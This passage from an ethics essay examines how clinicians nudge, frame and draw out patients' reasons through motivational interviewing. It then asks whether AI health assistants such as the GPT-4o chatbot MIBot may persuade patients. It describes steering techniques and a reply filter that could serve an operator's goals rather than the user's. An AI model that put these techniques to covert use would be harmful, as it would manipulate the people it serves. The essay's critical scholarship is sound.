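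Under Shaw and Elger's ranking, the doctor must tell the woman that her brother's bleed is weak evidence about her own odds. A stroke video could remove a bias or create one, and the doctor can find out which only by asking her afterwards what she thinks her chances are. Stating the benefits both before and after the side effects looks more like creating a bias, so the ranking would normally rule out some of what the 2010 essay recommends.

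Aggarwal, Davies and Sullivan (2014), in *"Nudge" in the clinical consultation*, use two invented patients with breast cancer to show how easily framing enters an ordinary conversation. Eve, 42, has an aggressive cancer and needs chemotherapy, but refuses it because she saw her mother suffer during treatment for lung cancer. Jennifer, 60, has a very good outlook and wants chemotherapy that would help about one in 100 women like her. Eve's doctor tells her that she has an 85% chance of avoiding a serious infection. Jennifer's doctor tells her that 15% of patients get an infection that puts them in hospital. The risk is the same, but each woman hears it framed to support her doctor's advice. Both women then have a week to think.

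Aggarwal and colleagues defend both doctors. They argue that illness and fear impair people's reasoning and that a doctor has some responsibility to correct this. They also acknowledge that these doctors are open about their opinions but not about their choice of figures. They suggest that the doctor could say "I am giving you the information in this way" and explain that it shows why she favours the treatment. This is an improvement, but Eve would still not have heard the other half of the statistic, which her doctor could give in one more sentence. Framing is unnecessary in Jennifer's case because, as Aggarwal and colleagues themselves point out, doctors may decline to give a treatment that would do more harm than good.

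Shlomo Cohen made the most ambitious case for nudging in *Nudging and Informed Consent* (2013). He concedes that it can exploit people's cognitive weaknesses improperly, but thinks that in many other conditions it can resolve the old conflict between doing good to patients and respecting their autonomy. Four of his claims drew a reply from Blumenthal-Barby (2013), in *On Nudging and Informed Consent*:

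- Cohen sees no threat to autonomy when a nudge leads to rational decision making. She answers that he never defines "rational". Telling a woman how her cancer risk compares with other women's adds information, but it works partly by alarming her.
- He thinks that even a nudge that exploits flawed thinking can be permissible if it does not deceive. She imagines a doctor who offers a patient $100,000 to choose one treatment, or who yells until the patient gives in. Neither deceives anyone.
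- He says that preferences produced in this way still count, because they are the patient's actual preferences. She compares them to preferences that a meddling neurosurgeon implants.
- He prefers nudges that change the patient's surroundings to those that act on the patient directly. She replies that what changes the surroundings of a choice also affects the chooser.

Her reply on deception is flawed because a $100,000 payment changes the patient's incentives and so isn't a nudge in Thaler and Sunstein's sense. Her objection about implanted preferences is stronger, but it applies better to a patient who never thinks about her choice again than to one who later reflects on it and is glad she made it.

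Other critics went further. Ploug and Holm, in *Doctors, Patients, and Nudging in the Clinical Context*, hold that nudging and informed consent are valuable in different domains, and that the existing ways of combining them fail to protect autonomy in the clinic. Simkulet, in *Nudging, informed consent and bullshit*, argues that the two are incompatible. "Bullshit" is Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to the truth. Gelfand, in *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge*, replies that a nudge need not be bullshit, and that even if it is, it does not necessarily invalidate consent. If it did, no valid consent would be possible where a doctor cannot avoid nudging.

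### Six questions about an attempt to influence

Of 23 papers on the ethics of health care nudges that Shang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges*, reviewed, 22 discussed autonomy. Blumenthal-Barby's own test, from 2012, includes autonomy but gives equal room to the relationship between the two people. It has three questions about autonomy:

1. Does the influence significantly block or burden any of the person's options?
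2. Does she know that someone is influencing her on purpose, and how?
3. What is her attitude to this kind of influence in this setting, or what would it be if she knew?

The other three concern the relationship:

1. What could she reasonably expect from this person?
2. What does this person owe her, and does that include promoting her autonomy?
3. Would the influence damage the relationship, for instance by implying that she is not an equal or not capable of reasoning?

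A shopkeeper who displays expensive goods prominently passes the test easily, because customers expect it and shopkeepers have no duty to promote their autonomy. The test is harder for a doctor to pass if, to get a woman at high risk of breast cancer to take a preventive drug, the doctor tells her only how her risk compares with other women's. Patients expect doctors to be straightforward and to help them weigh options against their own values, and this doctor does neither, even if the patient wouldn't mind. The test is therefore stricter than the advice in the 2010 essay, which recommended much the same technique for mammography.

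The third relationship question can distinguish between two doctors who both show a patient a vivid video of what may happen without surgery. One thinks the video will help him appreciate the danger better than talk would, and he can tell that she cares. The other thinks he is an idiot who would not follow the reasons, and he can tell that too. On Blumenthal-Barby's account, only the second doctor is wrong to show the video, because doing so damages his trust.

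Persuasion may be justified even when the patient wouldn't endorse it. For example, a competent patient hesitates over a psychiatric drug, and his doctor knows that without it he will lose the ability to make important medical decisions. She describes its benefits, then its risks, then its benefits again, to encourage him to take it. He probably wouldn't endorse this, so she infringes his autonomy now, but she may be right to do so to protect his autonomy later.

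The test is weakest on the patient's hypothetical attitude, as Blumenthal-Barby partly admits. Suppose a doctor quotes only the survival rate for an operation. The patient may object if she hears that the doctor did it to make her more likely to consent, but she may not if she hears that the doctor wanted to avoid frightening her and thought surgery suited her goals. Both descriptions can be true, and a doctor applying the test in private will naturally prefer the kinder one. Blumenthal-Barby's practical advice avoids this problem, since the doctor may begin with the survival rate but then says how many people die. Blumenthal-Barby asks for a little less straightforwardness with a patient who never exercises, and would let the doctor mention only the deaths.

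### What clinicians and patients accept

Doctors already use these methods, often without noticing. Kusterbeck (2025) reports in *Ethical Considerations if Doctors Persuade Patients* that Aliza Olive, a paediatric intensive care doctor, and her colleagues found nudging in 63 of 70 recorded conferences with families at one hospital. The most common nudge was stressing the benefits of following a recommendation.

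For *Pediatric Intensivists' Perspectives on Nudging* (2025), Olive, Wagner and colleagues asked 402 paediatric intensive care doctors whether they approved of nudging, and 132 replied. As many thought negative framing "extremely" permissible as thought it "not at all" permissible. Their views on saliency, drawing attention to particular facts, depended on the case. Stressing facts against a procedure seemed more acceptable for a child with a severe brain injury, and stressing facts in favour seemed more acceptable for a tracheostomy, a breathing hole in the neck. Olive suggested to Kusterbeck that the difference could reflect the doctors' assumptions about disability. The doctors also reported using saliency often and defaults least, but the researchers had seen the reverse in practice. Self-reports therefore appear to be a poor guide to what doctors do, and a doctor can hardly apply a rule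 about nudging to nudges she doesn't know she is making.

For *Critical Care Physicians’ Perspectives on Nudging in Communication*, Derek Soled and colleagues interviewed 54 intensive care doctors in Boston and got fuller answers. Forty-five of the doctors had no formal training in nudging. One thought it "unethical not to do it", while another found it "a little manipulative" and preferred to state an opinion openly. Younger doctors worried more about autonomy than senior ones. Many thought nudging less appropriate when no option was clearly better, which agrees with the 2010 rule, but one found it most effective in those cases. Several said they nudge less as the stakes rise, because they then say plainly what they think the family should do. Some of the praise for nudging is praise for guidance and honest advice, so the study probably overstates support for covert methods.

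Fridman, Hart and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications*, compared 89 doctors in their final year of residency with 336 laypeople from an online panel. Everyone read about two patients with incurable cancer. One wanted chemotherapy although his doctor recommended hospice care, which aims at comfort. The other wanted hospice care although her doctor recommended chemotherapy. The researchers varied at random whether the doctor used a nudge, and whether readers learned that a mistaken belief lay behind the patient's choice. The nudge was talk of meaningful time with family in the first story, and the story of a recent patient who had done well on chemotherapy in the second. These are the average ratings, out of seven, of how ethical the conversation was when readers heard nothing about a mistake:

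| | Laypeople, no nudge | Laypeople, nudge | Residents, no nudge | Residents, nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor favours hospice | 4.96 | 5.30 | 4.50 | 6.09 |
| Doctor favours chemotherapy | 4.36 | 5.65 | 4.59 | 5.23 |

Both the residents and the laypeople preferred the doctor who nudged. But the residents rated the hospice nudge as more ethical than the laypeople did, while the laypeople were keener to have their doctor use the chemotherapy nudge than the residents were to use it. People seem to approve of a nudge partly because they approve of the choice it encourages, so a doctor's feeling that her nudge is harmless is weak evidence that her patient would agree. Learning that the patient was mistaken did not change support for the nudge, although correcting mistakes is the main justification for nudging. The comparison also favored nudging, because the doctor who did not nudge chose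 not to use a method that would have made the patient more likely to follow his advice, and readers may have thought that he wasn't trying. The study did not include a doctor who argued the case well.

Patients asked about particular methods are less approving. Nancy Schoenborn and colleagues interviewed 20 older women around Baltimore for *Older women's perspectives on the ethics of persuasion in doctor-patient communication* (2024), asking about doctors who urge patients to stop having mammograms or to move out of their homes after repeated falls. Some opposed persuasion whatever its benefits, while others accepted it more readily when the harm to be avoided was severe and likely. The women minded facts and other patients' stories much less than emotional appeals, and rejected guilt trips and scare tactics. Asking a smoker to imagine his regret towards his children, as the 2010 essay recommends,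 would probably strike them as a guilt trip. Their tolerance of stories is more surprising, since a single vivid story is a well-known source of bias.

A larger survey, *The perceived ethical appropriateness of messaging on breast cancer screening cessation* (2025), asked 683 women aged 65 or over about a message giving reasons for stopping mammograms, such as guidelines and the harms of screening. About 76% thought it ethical for doctors to share the message and 11% did not. Versions with a stronger recommendation to stop scored lower. The women's comments suggest that their ratings depended partly on whether they took the message as information or as an attempt to persuade them.

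## The view that clinicians should draw out the patient's own reasons: motivational interviewing

Motivational interviewing is a counselling method in which the clinician, rather than arguing or nudging, asks and listens so that the patient makes the case for change. The American psychologist William Miller first described it in 1983 and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick of Cardiff University. In *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, Miller and Rollnick (2023) define it as a way of talking about change that strengthens people's own motivation and commitment. They count more than 2,000 controlled trials involving the method.

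Motivational interviewing began in addiction treatment. In *Conversations about Change*, Miller and Rollnick (2013) describe American clinics of the 1980s as often authoritarian and demeaning, with staff who saw patients as liars in denial. Miller knew little about alcoholism at first and mostly listened to his patients, who seemed open and well aware of what drinking was doing to them. He came to think that much of the "denial" was a response to the way staff spoke to people.

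Miller and Rollnick base their explanation on ambivalence, which means wanting to change and not wanting to at the same time. Most smokers know why they should stop, but they also have reasons to go on. When a doctor argues for stopping, she takes one side of a debate the smoker is already having with himself, and he tends to argue the other. He then hears himself defending cigarettes, and people tend to believe what they hear themselves say. If the doctor is arguing for change and the patient against it, Miller and Rollnick write, "you've got it exactly backward". They call a helper's urge to put people right the "righting reflex".

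### How the counsellor works

Miller and Rollnick, in *Motivational Interviewing*, the textbook now in its fourth edition, divide the work into four overlapping tasks and put each as a question:

- *Engaging* ("Can We Walk Together?"): the counsellor builds a working relationship, mostly by listening.
- *Focusing* ("Where Are We Going?"): the two agree on a particular change to talk about.
- *Evoking* ("Why Would You Go There?"): the counsellor draws out the person's own reasons for that change.
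- *Planning* ("How Will You Get There?"): they work out how to do it. The University at Buffalo's *MI Four Tasks* (2024), a handout for practitioners, advises starting this only when the person seems ready, and asking permission before offering information or suggestions.

The basic skills are open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. A reflection is a statement that restates what the person said or seemed to mean. *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), a guide from the US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), recommends that counsellors make two or three reflections for each question they ask.

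The counsellor listens for two kinds of statement. *Change talk* is anything the person says in favour of changing, from a wish ("I'd like to stop") to a promise or a first step already taken. *Sustain talk* is anything in favour of staying the same. An ambivalent person produces both, often in one sentence. SAMHSA tells counsellors to draw out and reinforce change talk, and to acknowledge sustain talk without encouraging more of it. It cites studies in which more sustain talk was associated with worse results and more change talk with better ones. These are correlations, and people who were going to change anyway probably talk differently from the start.

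### A conversation with a smoker

Martin, a hypothetical 55-year-old bus driver who smokes twenty cigarettes a day, sees a nurse about a cough. The nurse asks if they can talk about his smoking (*asking permission*), then asks what he thinks of it (*open question*). Martin says that a cigarette is the only real break he gets on a shift, but that his four-year-old granddaughter has started imitating his cough.

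What Martin says about his breaks is sustain talk, and what he says about his granddaughter is change talk. The nurse says, "Those breaks matter to you, and you don't like her copying that cough" (*double-sided reflection*). She joins the two halves with "and" and puts the change talk last so he can naturally carry on from there. Martin says everybody laughs at the cough, but he doesn't want to be a grandad who can't manage the stairs. The nurse replies, "You want to be able to keep up with her" (*complex reflection*, a guess at what he means).

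He agrees, then adds that he tried patches two years ago, lasted nine days and was unbearable to live with. The nurse says, "You drove that bus for nine days without one" (*affirmation*). She has picked out the part of his story about failing that suggests he can quit. An adviser with the righting reflex would instead have started explaining that there are better treatments now.

Next she asks how important stopping is to him, from 0 to 10, and he says six. "Why six and not two?" she asks (*scaling question*). He can answer only by giving reasons to stop, whereas "Why not nine?" would have brought out reasons to carry on. She then sums up: "You'd miss the breaks, and the cough bothers you, you want to keep up with your granddaughter, and you've done nine days before" (*summary*). "What do you think you'll do?" (*key question*). Martin thinks he might try again after Christmas. She asks whether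 he would like to hear about other ways of stopping (*asking permission again*). If he had backed away, she would have gone back to listening instead of pressing him for a quit date.

Martin has heard his reason about his granddaughter three times, once from himself, once in a reflection and once in the summary, but he has heard about the nine unbearable days only once. The nurse told him nothing false and added no reason of her own. But a nurse who wanted him to keep smoking could have had much the same conversation, reflecting the precious breaks and the misery of the patches instead, also without saying anything false.

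### Why its defenders prefer it to argument

Miller and Rollnick think that anyone who sets out to persuade, fix or correct a person has "already lost the person-centered path". The respectful clinician Kaldjian describes offers reasons and leaves the patient free to reject them. Miller and Rollnick think this still treats the clinician as the expert who has what the patient lacks, and often leaves the patient defending himself. A motivational interviewer assumes that the patient already has most of what he needs, including good reasons for what he has been doing. If he changes, he acts on reasons he had before they met. The interviewer also tells him outright that the choice is his, which Miller and Rollnick say often makes people less defensive.

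In a motivational interviewing training exercise run around the world, a helper lectures a volunteer on why and how to make a change. About one person in 20 finds this helpful, and most of the others feel annoyed, judged or powerless. When the helper instead asks a few open questions and listens, people usually say they feel understood and more hopeful. These are impressions from training sessions, but they are consistent with the theory behind the method.

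Much of this shows that argument can backfire, but it doesn't settle whether drawing out patients' own reasons is more *respectful*. Miller and Rollnick themselves say of getting people to voice the reasons for change that "any successful salesperson knows this". A salesman may have manipulated a customer even if the customer came up with his own reasons for buying the car. Argument is in one respect more open, since a patient who hears an argument knows what the doctor wants and why.

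The method also depends on the patient being ambivalent. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick (2009) say that it cannot create motivation that someone lacks and is not a way of correcting mistaken beliefs. Horace Johnson wants to live and believes that his gangrenous toe will heal. A counsellor could reflect both back to him, but that would not tell him that he is wrong about the toe. Somebody has to offer him the facts, even if she first asks whether he wants to hear them.

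### When the counsellor should stay neutral

Motivational interviewing moves people in a direction, so the counsellor has to decide whether to steer. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, wants counsellors to make this choice consciously every time. His clearest case for neutrality is a client deciding whether to have children, which he thinks is none of a counsellor's business. His clear cases for steering are a man who injects a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine and a soldier who plays Russian roulette in his spare time. He is less sure about a teenager wondering whether to use condoms, though he leans towards steering.

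To sort such cases, Miller borrows a "waitress test" from his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who works ten hours a day on her feet and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would mind if the counsellor had no opinion. She probably would in the case of the injections, but probably not in the case of the children. The test is useful for catching counsellors who stay neutral out of timidity, but it measures what a sensible outsider would tolerate, which is not always what is good for the client.

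It is hard for a counsellor to stay neutral. Carl Rogers, the founder of client-centred therapy, rejected the idea of rewarding some of a client's statements over others, but a former student analysed his transcripts and found that he did so. To stay neutral, Miller recommends the *decisional balance*, in which the counsellor asks about the advantages and disadvantages of each choice and gives both sides equal room in her questions, reflections and summaries. Miller and Rollnick provisionally hold that this is not motivational interviewing, because it does not aim at change.

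Swindell and colleagues put the same limit on nudging. A doctor using Miller's rule with the woman who refused the blood thinner would favour her reasons for taking it only if the drug clearly served her own goals. Otherwise, the doctor would explore her reasons for and against it evenly.

### The charge of hidden steering

The main ethical objection concerns which of the patient's statements the counsellor chooses to reflect back. In *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, Black and Forsberg (2020) argue that reinforcing any talk that favours one outcome, whether or not it reflects the patient's deeper values, may change what he does. Good reasons on the other side get too little attention, so he may decide without having thought the matter through. That would be manipulation, even though he gave the reasons himself.

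Miller replied to a critic of the method's ethics as early as 1995, in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*. In the 2009 article, he and Rollnick insist that the method is not a trick, because it only brings out arguments that a person already has. They say it should be used only for changes in the person's own interest, and that using it to sell a product, fill private treatment beds or get consent for research would be unethical. They also make a stronger claim, which Black and Forsberg quote, that the method has no basis to work unless the change fits the person's own goals or values.

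That claim does not settle much, because an ambivalent person has goals on both sides, and a counsellor could bring out either set and still reach a result that fits some of his values. Martin wants to keep up with his granddaughter, but he also wants his breaks. The method often fails, as Black and Helgason (2018) point out in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care*, but the fact that some people resist does not show that nobody was manipulated. To know whether a particular person was manipulated, one would need to know what he valued before the conversation.

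Miller is more candid in *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"* (2012), where he says that counsellors clearly can steer people, and that unease about this grows when the person does not know it is happening. His explanation of why the method works adds to the problem, since he thinks people move towards what they hear themselves argue as long as they do not feel coerced or unduly influenced. Telling Martin exactly how the nurse chooses her reflections might therefore weaken their effect, and a trial could test whether it does.

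Self-determination theorists, psychologists who study when people act willingly and when under pressure, doubt that change talk proves much about willingness. Vansteenkiste, Williams and Resnicow (2012) observe in *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* that a smoker who feels guilty about neglecting his health may also say that he needs to stop. A counsellor who counts such remarks as success may only be counting signs of shame. According to *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*, pushing for more such remarks is likely to make the conversation more controlling and the result worse.

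None of these ethicists wants to ban motivational interviewing. Black and Helgason consider conversations that encourage dying patients to tell their families the prognosis. Telling them lets relatives prepare for the death, but it may not suit a patient who is estranged from them. Black and Helgason think the counsellor should be neutral, other things being equal. But neutrality is harder to learn than steering, and a counsellor who promises it and then steers has deceived the patient. They therefore allow steering if the counsellor is open about her aims and methods and the patient agrees, though they are not certain that agreement would excuse any manipulation that followed.

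Black and Forsberg put more weight on the benefit. They accept some risk of manipulation when the counsellor encourages people at risk of HIV to take preventive drugs, because the drugs clearly help most of those who use them. But they don't think a counsellor's good intentions are enough of a safeguard. Their example is a cancer doctor who sincerely wants what is best for his patient but is wrong about what that is when he steers her towards another round of chemotherapy. So they don't think the individual practitioner should decide alone what counts as a proper goal.

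### What the trials found

If the method had little effect, it would raise fewer ethical worries but also be less useful. Supporters put its gain over comparison treatments at 10–15%, a figure that Lundahl and Burke's *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems* (2025) takes from a 2010 meta-analysis led by Lundahl. A stricter assessment, *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* (2018), is less encouraging. Its reviewers graded 155 comparisons from earlier reviews and rated the evidence as very low quality for 57, low for 71 and moderate for 27. Of those 27, 11 showed a statistically significant benefit, mostly lasting less than six months.

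*Emergency Department–Initiated Tobacco Control* (2017) pooled eight studies that combined motivational interviewing at the hospital with follow-up telephone calls. Smokers in the treated groups were 1.39 times as likely to have quit at follow-up (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.92), so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly a doubling. Across all the emergency-department programmes in the review, the benefit was no longer statistically significant after a year.

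Motivational interviewing began as a treatment for problem drinking, but the evidence that it reduces alcohol and drug use is thin, at least in the groups covered by recent reviews. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* includes a meta-analysis of three studies of people who are homeless. It found an average reduction of 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect, with a confidence interval from a reduction of 0.56 to a slight increase. The reviewers had low confidence in two of the three studies, and the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a large benefit or a large harm. *Motivational interviewing for substance use among adults in low- and middle-income countries* reports better outcomes in seven of 11 studies. But some of them combined the method with other treatments, such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which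 may explain the improvement.

Claims about vaccination are bolder. *Pediatric Vaccine Hesitancy in the United States* (2025), a narrative review, calls the method "highly effective" and relies partly on work in Quebec maternity wards. *Psychological mechanisms and interventions directed at vaccination attitudes* summarises one large Canadian study of this kind, in which 1,140 infants whose mothers had a motivational session soon after the birth were more likely to complete their vaccinations than 1,343 others. The mothers in the comparison group had either been screened out or declined to take part, and mothers who decline a talk about vaccines are probably less keen on vaccines to begin with.

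A randomised trial found no such benefit. In *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention*, researchers assigned ten US veterans' health facilities either to train their staff in motivational interviewing or to continue their usual promotion of vaccines. Among 338,718 patients, the share who had a COVID-19 vaccine did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial took place in 2022 and 2023, when uptake had already slowed, and it tested staff training across whole facilities, so it is weaker evidence about what a skilled counsellor can do with one hesitant patient.

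That gap matters because the method is hard to do well. Black and Helgason cite a review of training in addiction services which concluded that proficiency may take years, and they note that nobody has rigorously established how well the method works in ordinary practice. A script does not replace that proficiency, and Miller and Rollnick report that studies without a counsellor's manual found effects twice as large as studies with one. In one of their own trials, which found almost no effect on drug use, the manual required counsellors to end the single session with a plan for change, whether or not the client was ready. About two-thirds of the clients grew more committed during the session, and as a group they stayed almost entirely off drugs for a year. The remaining third became much less committed when the planning began, and they kept using drugs, though half as often as before. Miller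 and Rollnick blame the manual, which is plausible, but they arrived at this explanation after the trial, and those clients may have been less committed all along.

### Language models as motivational interviewers

A language model can have the conversation at any hour and at little cost, and it doesn't need a clinician's years of training. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* with MIBot, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They started with three lines telling the model to act as a skilled motivational interviewer. This version of the chatbot talked too much, made assumptions about the person's smoking and raised the subject too soon. Over many rounds, clinicians reviewed practice conversations and the team rewrote the instructions.

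The final version tells the model to offer complex reflections, talk no more than the client, give no advice without permission and avoid openings such as "It sounds like". The model must also wait for signs of readiness, such as more change talk, before it asks permission to plan, which applies the lesson of the failed manual. A second copy of GPT-4o checks each reply and rejects any that "explicitly reinforces or validates the client's status quo", and the system then writes another. MIBot therefore steers the client partly by filtering its own replies. Few people would object to this when the goal is to quit smoking, but the same filter would work just as well for a goal that suited the operator and not the user. An outsider can inspect MIBot's leanings because they are written down, which is an advantage over a human counsellor, although a user sees only the conversation.

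Ali and colleagues recruited 106 people online who smoked at least five cigarettes a day, nearly all with little confidence that they could stop. Each had one typed conversation with the chatbot MIBot, lasting 19 minutes on average. By a standard coding scheme, 98% of MIBot's remarks were consistent with motivational interviewing, compared with 92% in transcripts of good human counselling and 48% in transcripts of poor counselling. Of the smokers' remarks for or against change, 59% favoured change, compared with 53% in the good transcripts. GPT-4o, the model behind MIBot, also did the coding, but on ten transcripts its codes agreed fairly well with those of four human raters. The scheme records what kind of remark was made but not whether it came at the right moment, which is much of what makes a counsellor skilled. On a questionnaire about empathy, smokers gave MIBot 42 out of 50, while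 nurses in an earlier study averaged 46.

| Smokers' own ratings, 0 to 10 | Before | One week after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that they could stop | 2.8 | 4.5 | +1.7 |
| Importance of stopping | 5.7 | 6.1 | +0.5 |
| Readiness to stop now | 5.2 | 5.5 | +0.3 (not significant) |

The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the gain in confidence came from MIBot. The researchers selected people largely because their confidence was low, and people chosen for a low score tend to score higher the next time anyway. Participants were also paid, and may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About 14% became less confident. Confidence does predict later success in quitting, but a higher rating after a week does not show that someone will go a year without cigarettes. Ali and colleagues planned a randomised trial against a simpler digital aid, and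 other researchers have run a trial of a motivational interviewing chatbot for colorectal cancer screening.

Other studies provide less evidence about patients. *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026) uses language models to play the clients, so it can test technique but not whether anyone changes. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) told GPT-3.5 to persuade an invented patient to go to physiotherapy, and 27 observers rated some of the dialogues. The model sounded more persuasive when the instructions made it assertive or gave it the patient's age and former job. In one dialogue, it replied to the patient's reluctance with "I hear you" and then described his lack of motivation back to him. A reader could easily mistake this for motivational interviewing, but the study did not use that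 method, and the model's instructions were to persuade him.

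## Whether the permission to persuade passes to an AI health assistant

Language models can already imitate the ways in which clinicians persuade. Whether they may use them on patients is a separate question, and people who think so often appeal to the example of the clinic. Their argument runs like this:

1. A clinician may try to change a competent patient's mind about her health, within limits.
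2. Certain facts make this permissible. The clinician owes the patient loyalty, knows her case, has a relationship with her that she chose to enter, answers for any harm, and can spend only so much time on only so many people.
3. Whatever makes an act permissible for one adviser makes it permissible for any other adviser of whom the same facts hold.
4. An AI health assistant shares the facts that matter, or a company could build one that does.
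5. So an AI health assistant may try to change a person's mind about her health, within the same limits.

The third step is hard to reject, since it only requires treating like cases alike. The problem is the second step, which lists five facts about clinicians without separating the ones that give them permission to persuade from the ones that don't. Until we know which ones do, we can't tell whether the fourth step is true.

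### Which facts about clinicians matter

One way to sort them is to keep the clinician human and take away one fact at a time.

Suppose the woman who refused the blood thinner has a doctor who receives money from the manufacturer for every patient who starts the drug. The doctor may still explain the odds, especially if the doctor mentions the payment, because the woman can check them elsewhere. But nobody would trust this doctor to choose which odds to mention. Swindell and colleagues let doctors frame risks for the patient's good but not for the doctor's own gain. The justification for steering patients therefore depends partly on the doctor's loyalty to them.

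Some kinds of persuasion require more knowledge of the patient than others. A doctor who has never met the woman can correct a mistake about her risk of stroke if he knows her age and blood pressure, but he can't tell her that she fears bleeding too much, because he doesn't know what she cares about. That is why the Emanuels thought doctors in walk-in centres might do best to just give information.

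The case is different when the doctor is not treating the woman. A cardiologist who overhears her at a dinner party may tell her she should reconsider, but if he followed her from room to room with more arguments, she could fairly object that she had never asked him. An anonymous retired doctor on an internet forum may give her excellent reasons, but if the advice harms her, she cannot make him explain himself or put things right, so she has less reason to take what he says on trust.

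Doctors' limited time has restricted how much they persuade patients, but it does not justify persuasion. A doctor with more free time would have the same right to persuade. Medicine has hardly needed a rule against calling patients every evening to ask them to reconsider a refusal, because doctors have rarely had the time to do it.

If these cases are right, an adviser needs almost no special standing to offer true reasons, as relatives and leaflets do all the time. The clinician's standing matters when she does something the patient can't easily check or escape, such as choosing which of two accurate statistics to present, judging the patient's priorities, or returning to a subject the patient has closed. An AI health assistant therefore hardly needs the clinical precedent to explain why a stroke is more likely than a bleed, but it relies on that precedent fully if it uses the techniques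 in *Beneficent Persuasion*.

Loyalty is the hardest of these facts to find in an AI system. Its users usually also deal with the company that runs it, which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, call a layered relationship. Medicine can be similar, because an insurer may be involved whose aims differ from those of both doctor and patient. Earp and colleagues also draw a comparison with a nanny, who looks after a child but works for the parents. The parents care about the child for the child's own sake, and the nanny may come to do so too. But a company has an interest in keeping its users engaged, can change the system's behaviour whenever it likes, and need not care about any particular user.

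Earp and colleagues do not think money alone is the problem, since nurses would also stop coming if nobody paid them. They expect AI systems to do some things better than people, because the systems don't tire or lose patience and may reach people who are too ashamed to see a human therapist. They are more doubtful about authority, since legitimate authority over someone may require the ability to take moral responsibility, which many philosophers think AI systems lack. This is a serious objection to an AI that gives orders but a weaker one to an AI that gives reasons, because whether a reason is good does not depend on the authority of whoever offers it.

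Patients may still defer to the system. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that these systems invite people to experience their output as if a person meant it, even when they know that no person did. A patient could then credit an assistant with loyalty and understanding it does not have. Klenk also warns that someone can pursue a good end, such as healthier behaviour, by manipulative means, and leaves open whether a system that only simulates understanding may ever influence people for their own good. The three answers to this question below differ mainly over how much a human must contribute.

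### Letting patients choose how an AI talks to them

The most permissive answer comes from Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*. The group includes Julian Savulescu, who wanted doctors to be "argument-providers". They began with a worry about machine paternalism, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which advised on cancer treatment and ranked treatments by how much they lengthened life rather than by quality of life. They asked whether a language model could instead adapt to the patient. Some patients want a long discussion of their values, and others want to hear what to do, but few clinicians have the time or skill to switch between styles.

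They took a case from the Emanuels' article, a 43-year-old woman with a 3.5-centimetre, oestrogen-sensitive breast cancer. For each of the four models of the doctor's role, they gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, the details of the case and the Emanuels' description of that role, and told it to write a conversation between this patient and a doctor of that kind. They then checked the transcripts against the descriptions.

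The paternalistic doctor in GPT-4's dialogue recommended removing the whole breast, mentioned the smaller operation mainly to argue against it, and warned that delay could let the cancer progress. The informative doctor set out surgery, radiation, hormone therapy and chemotherapy and left the patient to weigh them. The interpretive doctor asked what mattered most in her life, heard about her children and her work as a legal aide, and arrived at a plan to avoid chemotherapy if possible. The deliberative doctor recommended removing only the lump, followed by radiation.

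The choice of style changed the treatment as well as the tone, so a patient who chooses a style may also be choosing an operation without knowing it.

GPT-4 also did not fully follow its instructions for the deliberative conversation. The prompt described a deliberative doctor as one who suggests why some health-related values are worthier than others. In the published extracts, the doctor instead asks which values "resonate more with you" and fits the treatment to the answer, which is closer to the Emanuels' interpretive doctor. The demonstration therefore gives the least support to the deliberative style, the only one that involves real moral persuasion.

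Zohny and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single case and no real patients, and that the same prompt can produce different answers. GPT-4 also wrote the patient's lines, so any fear or stubbornness in these conversations came from the model. The exercise shows that a language model can write in recognisably different clinical styles. A companion article, BMJ's *The doctor will speak as you prefer?* (2025), acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether a choice of style would help patients understand their condition, make better decisions or keep to their treatment.

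Zohny and colleagues' moral argument, that patients' autonomy gives them a reason to want a say in how others discuss their health with them, does not depend on the demonstration. It adds consent to the argument from precedent, because a person who selects a deliberative assistant has agreed to be argued with, whereas doctors rarely ask patients whether they want that. They even imagine a "devil's advocate" that attacks a patient's preferences to make sure she has thought them through. They suggest that people might accept this more readily from a machine than from their own doctor, and cite an experiment in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid to disclose things about themselves.

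Zohny and colleagues worry first that people will choose the style that leaves their beliefs alone. If the woman who refused the blood thinner picks the informative style, the assistant may answer her questions accurately but never challenge her idea that her brother's bleed predicts her own. A human doctor who meant only to inform her might notice the mistake. A patient who likes to defer may likewise pick a style that encourages more deference. They call this an echo chamber. They note that the present lottery, in which patients get whichever doctor is on duty, at least exposes people to several styles, though they think it is unfair to patients. They propose another chatbot to explain the trade-offs between the styles. This would help patients who have never heard of the styles, but not those who choose one to avoid hearing something unwelcome.

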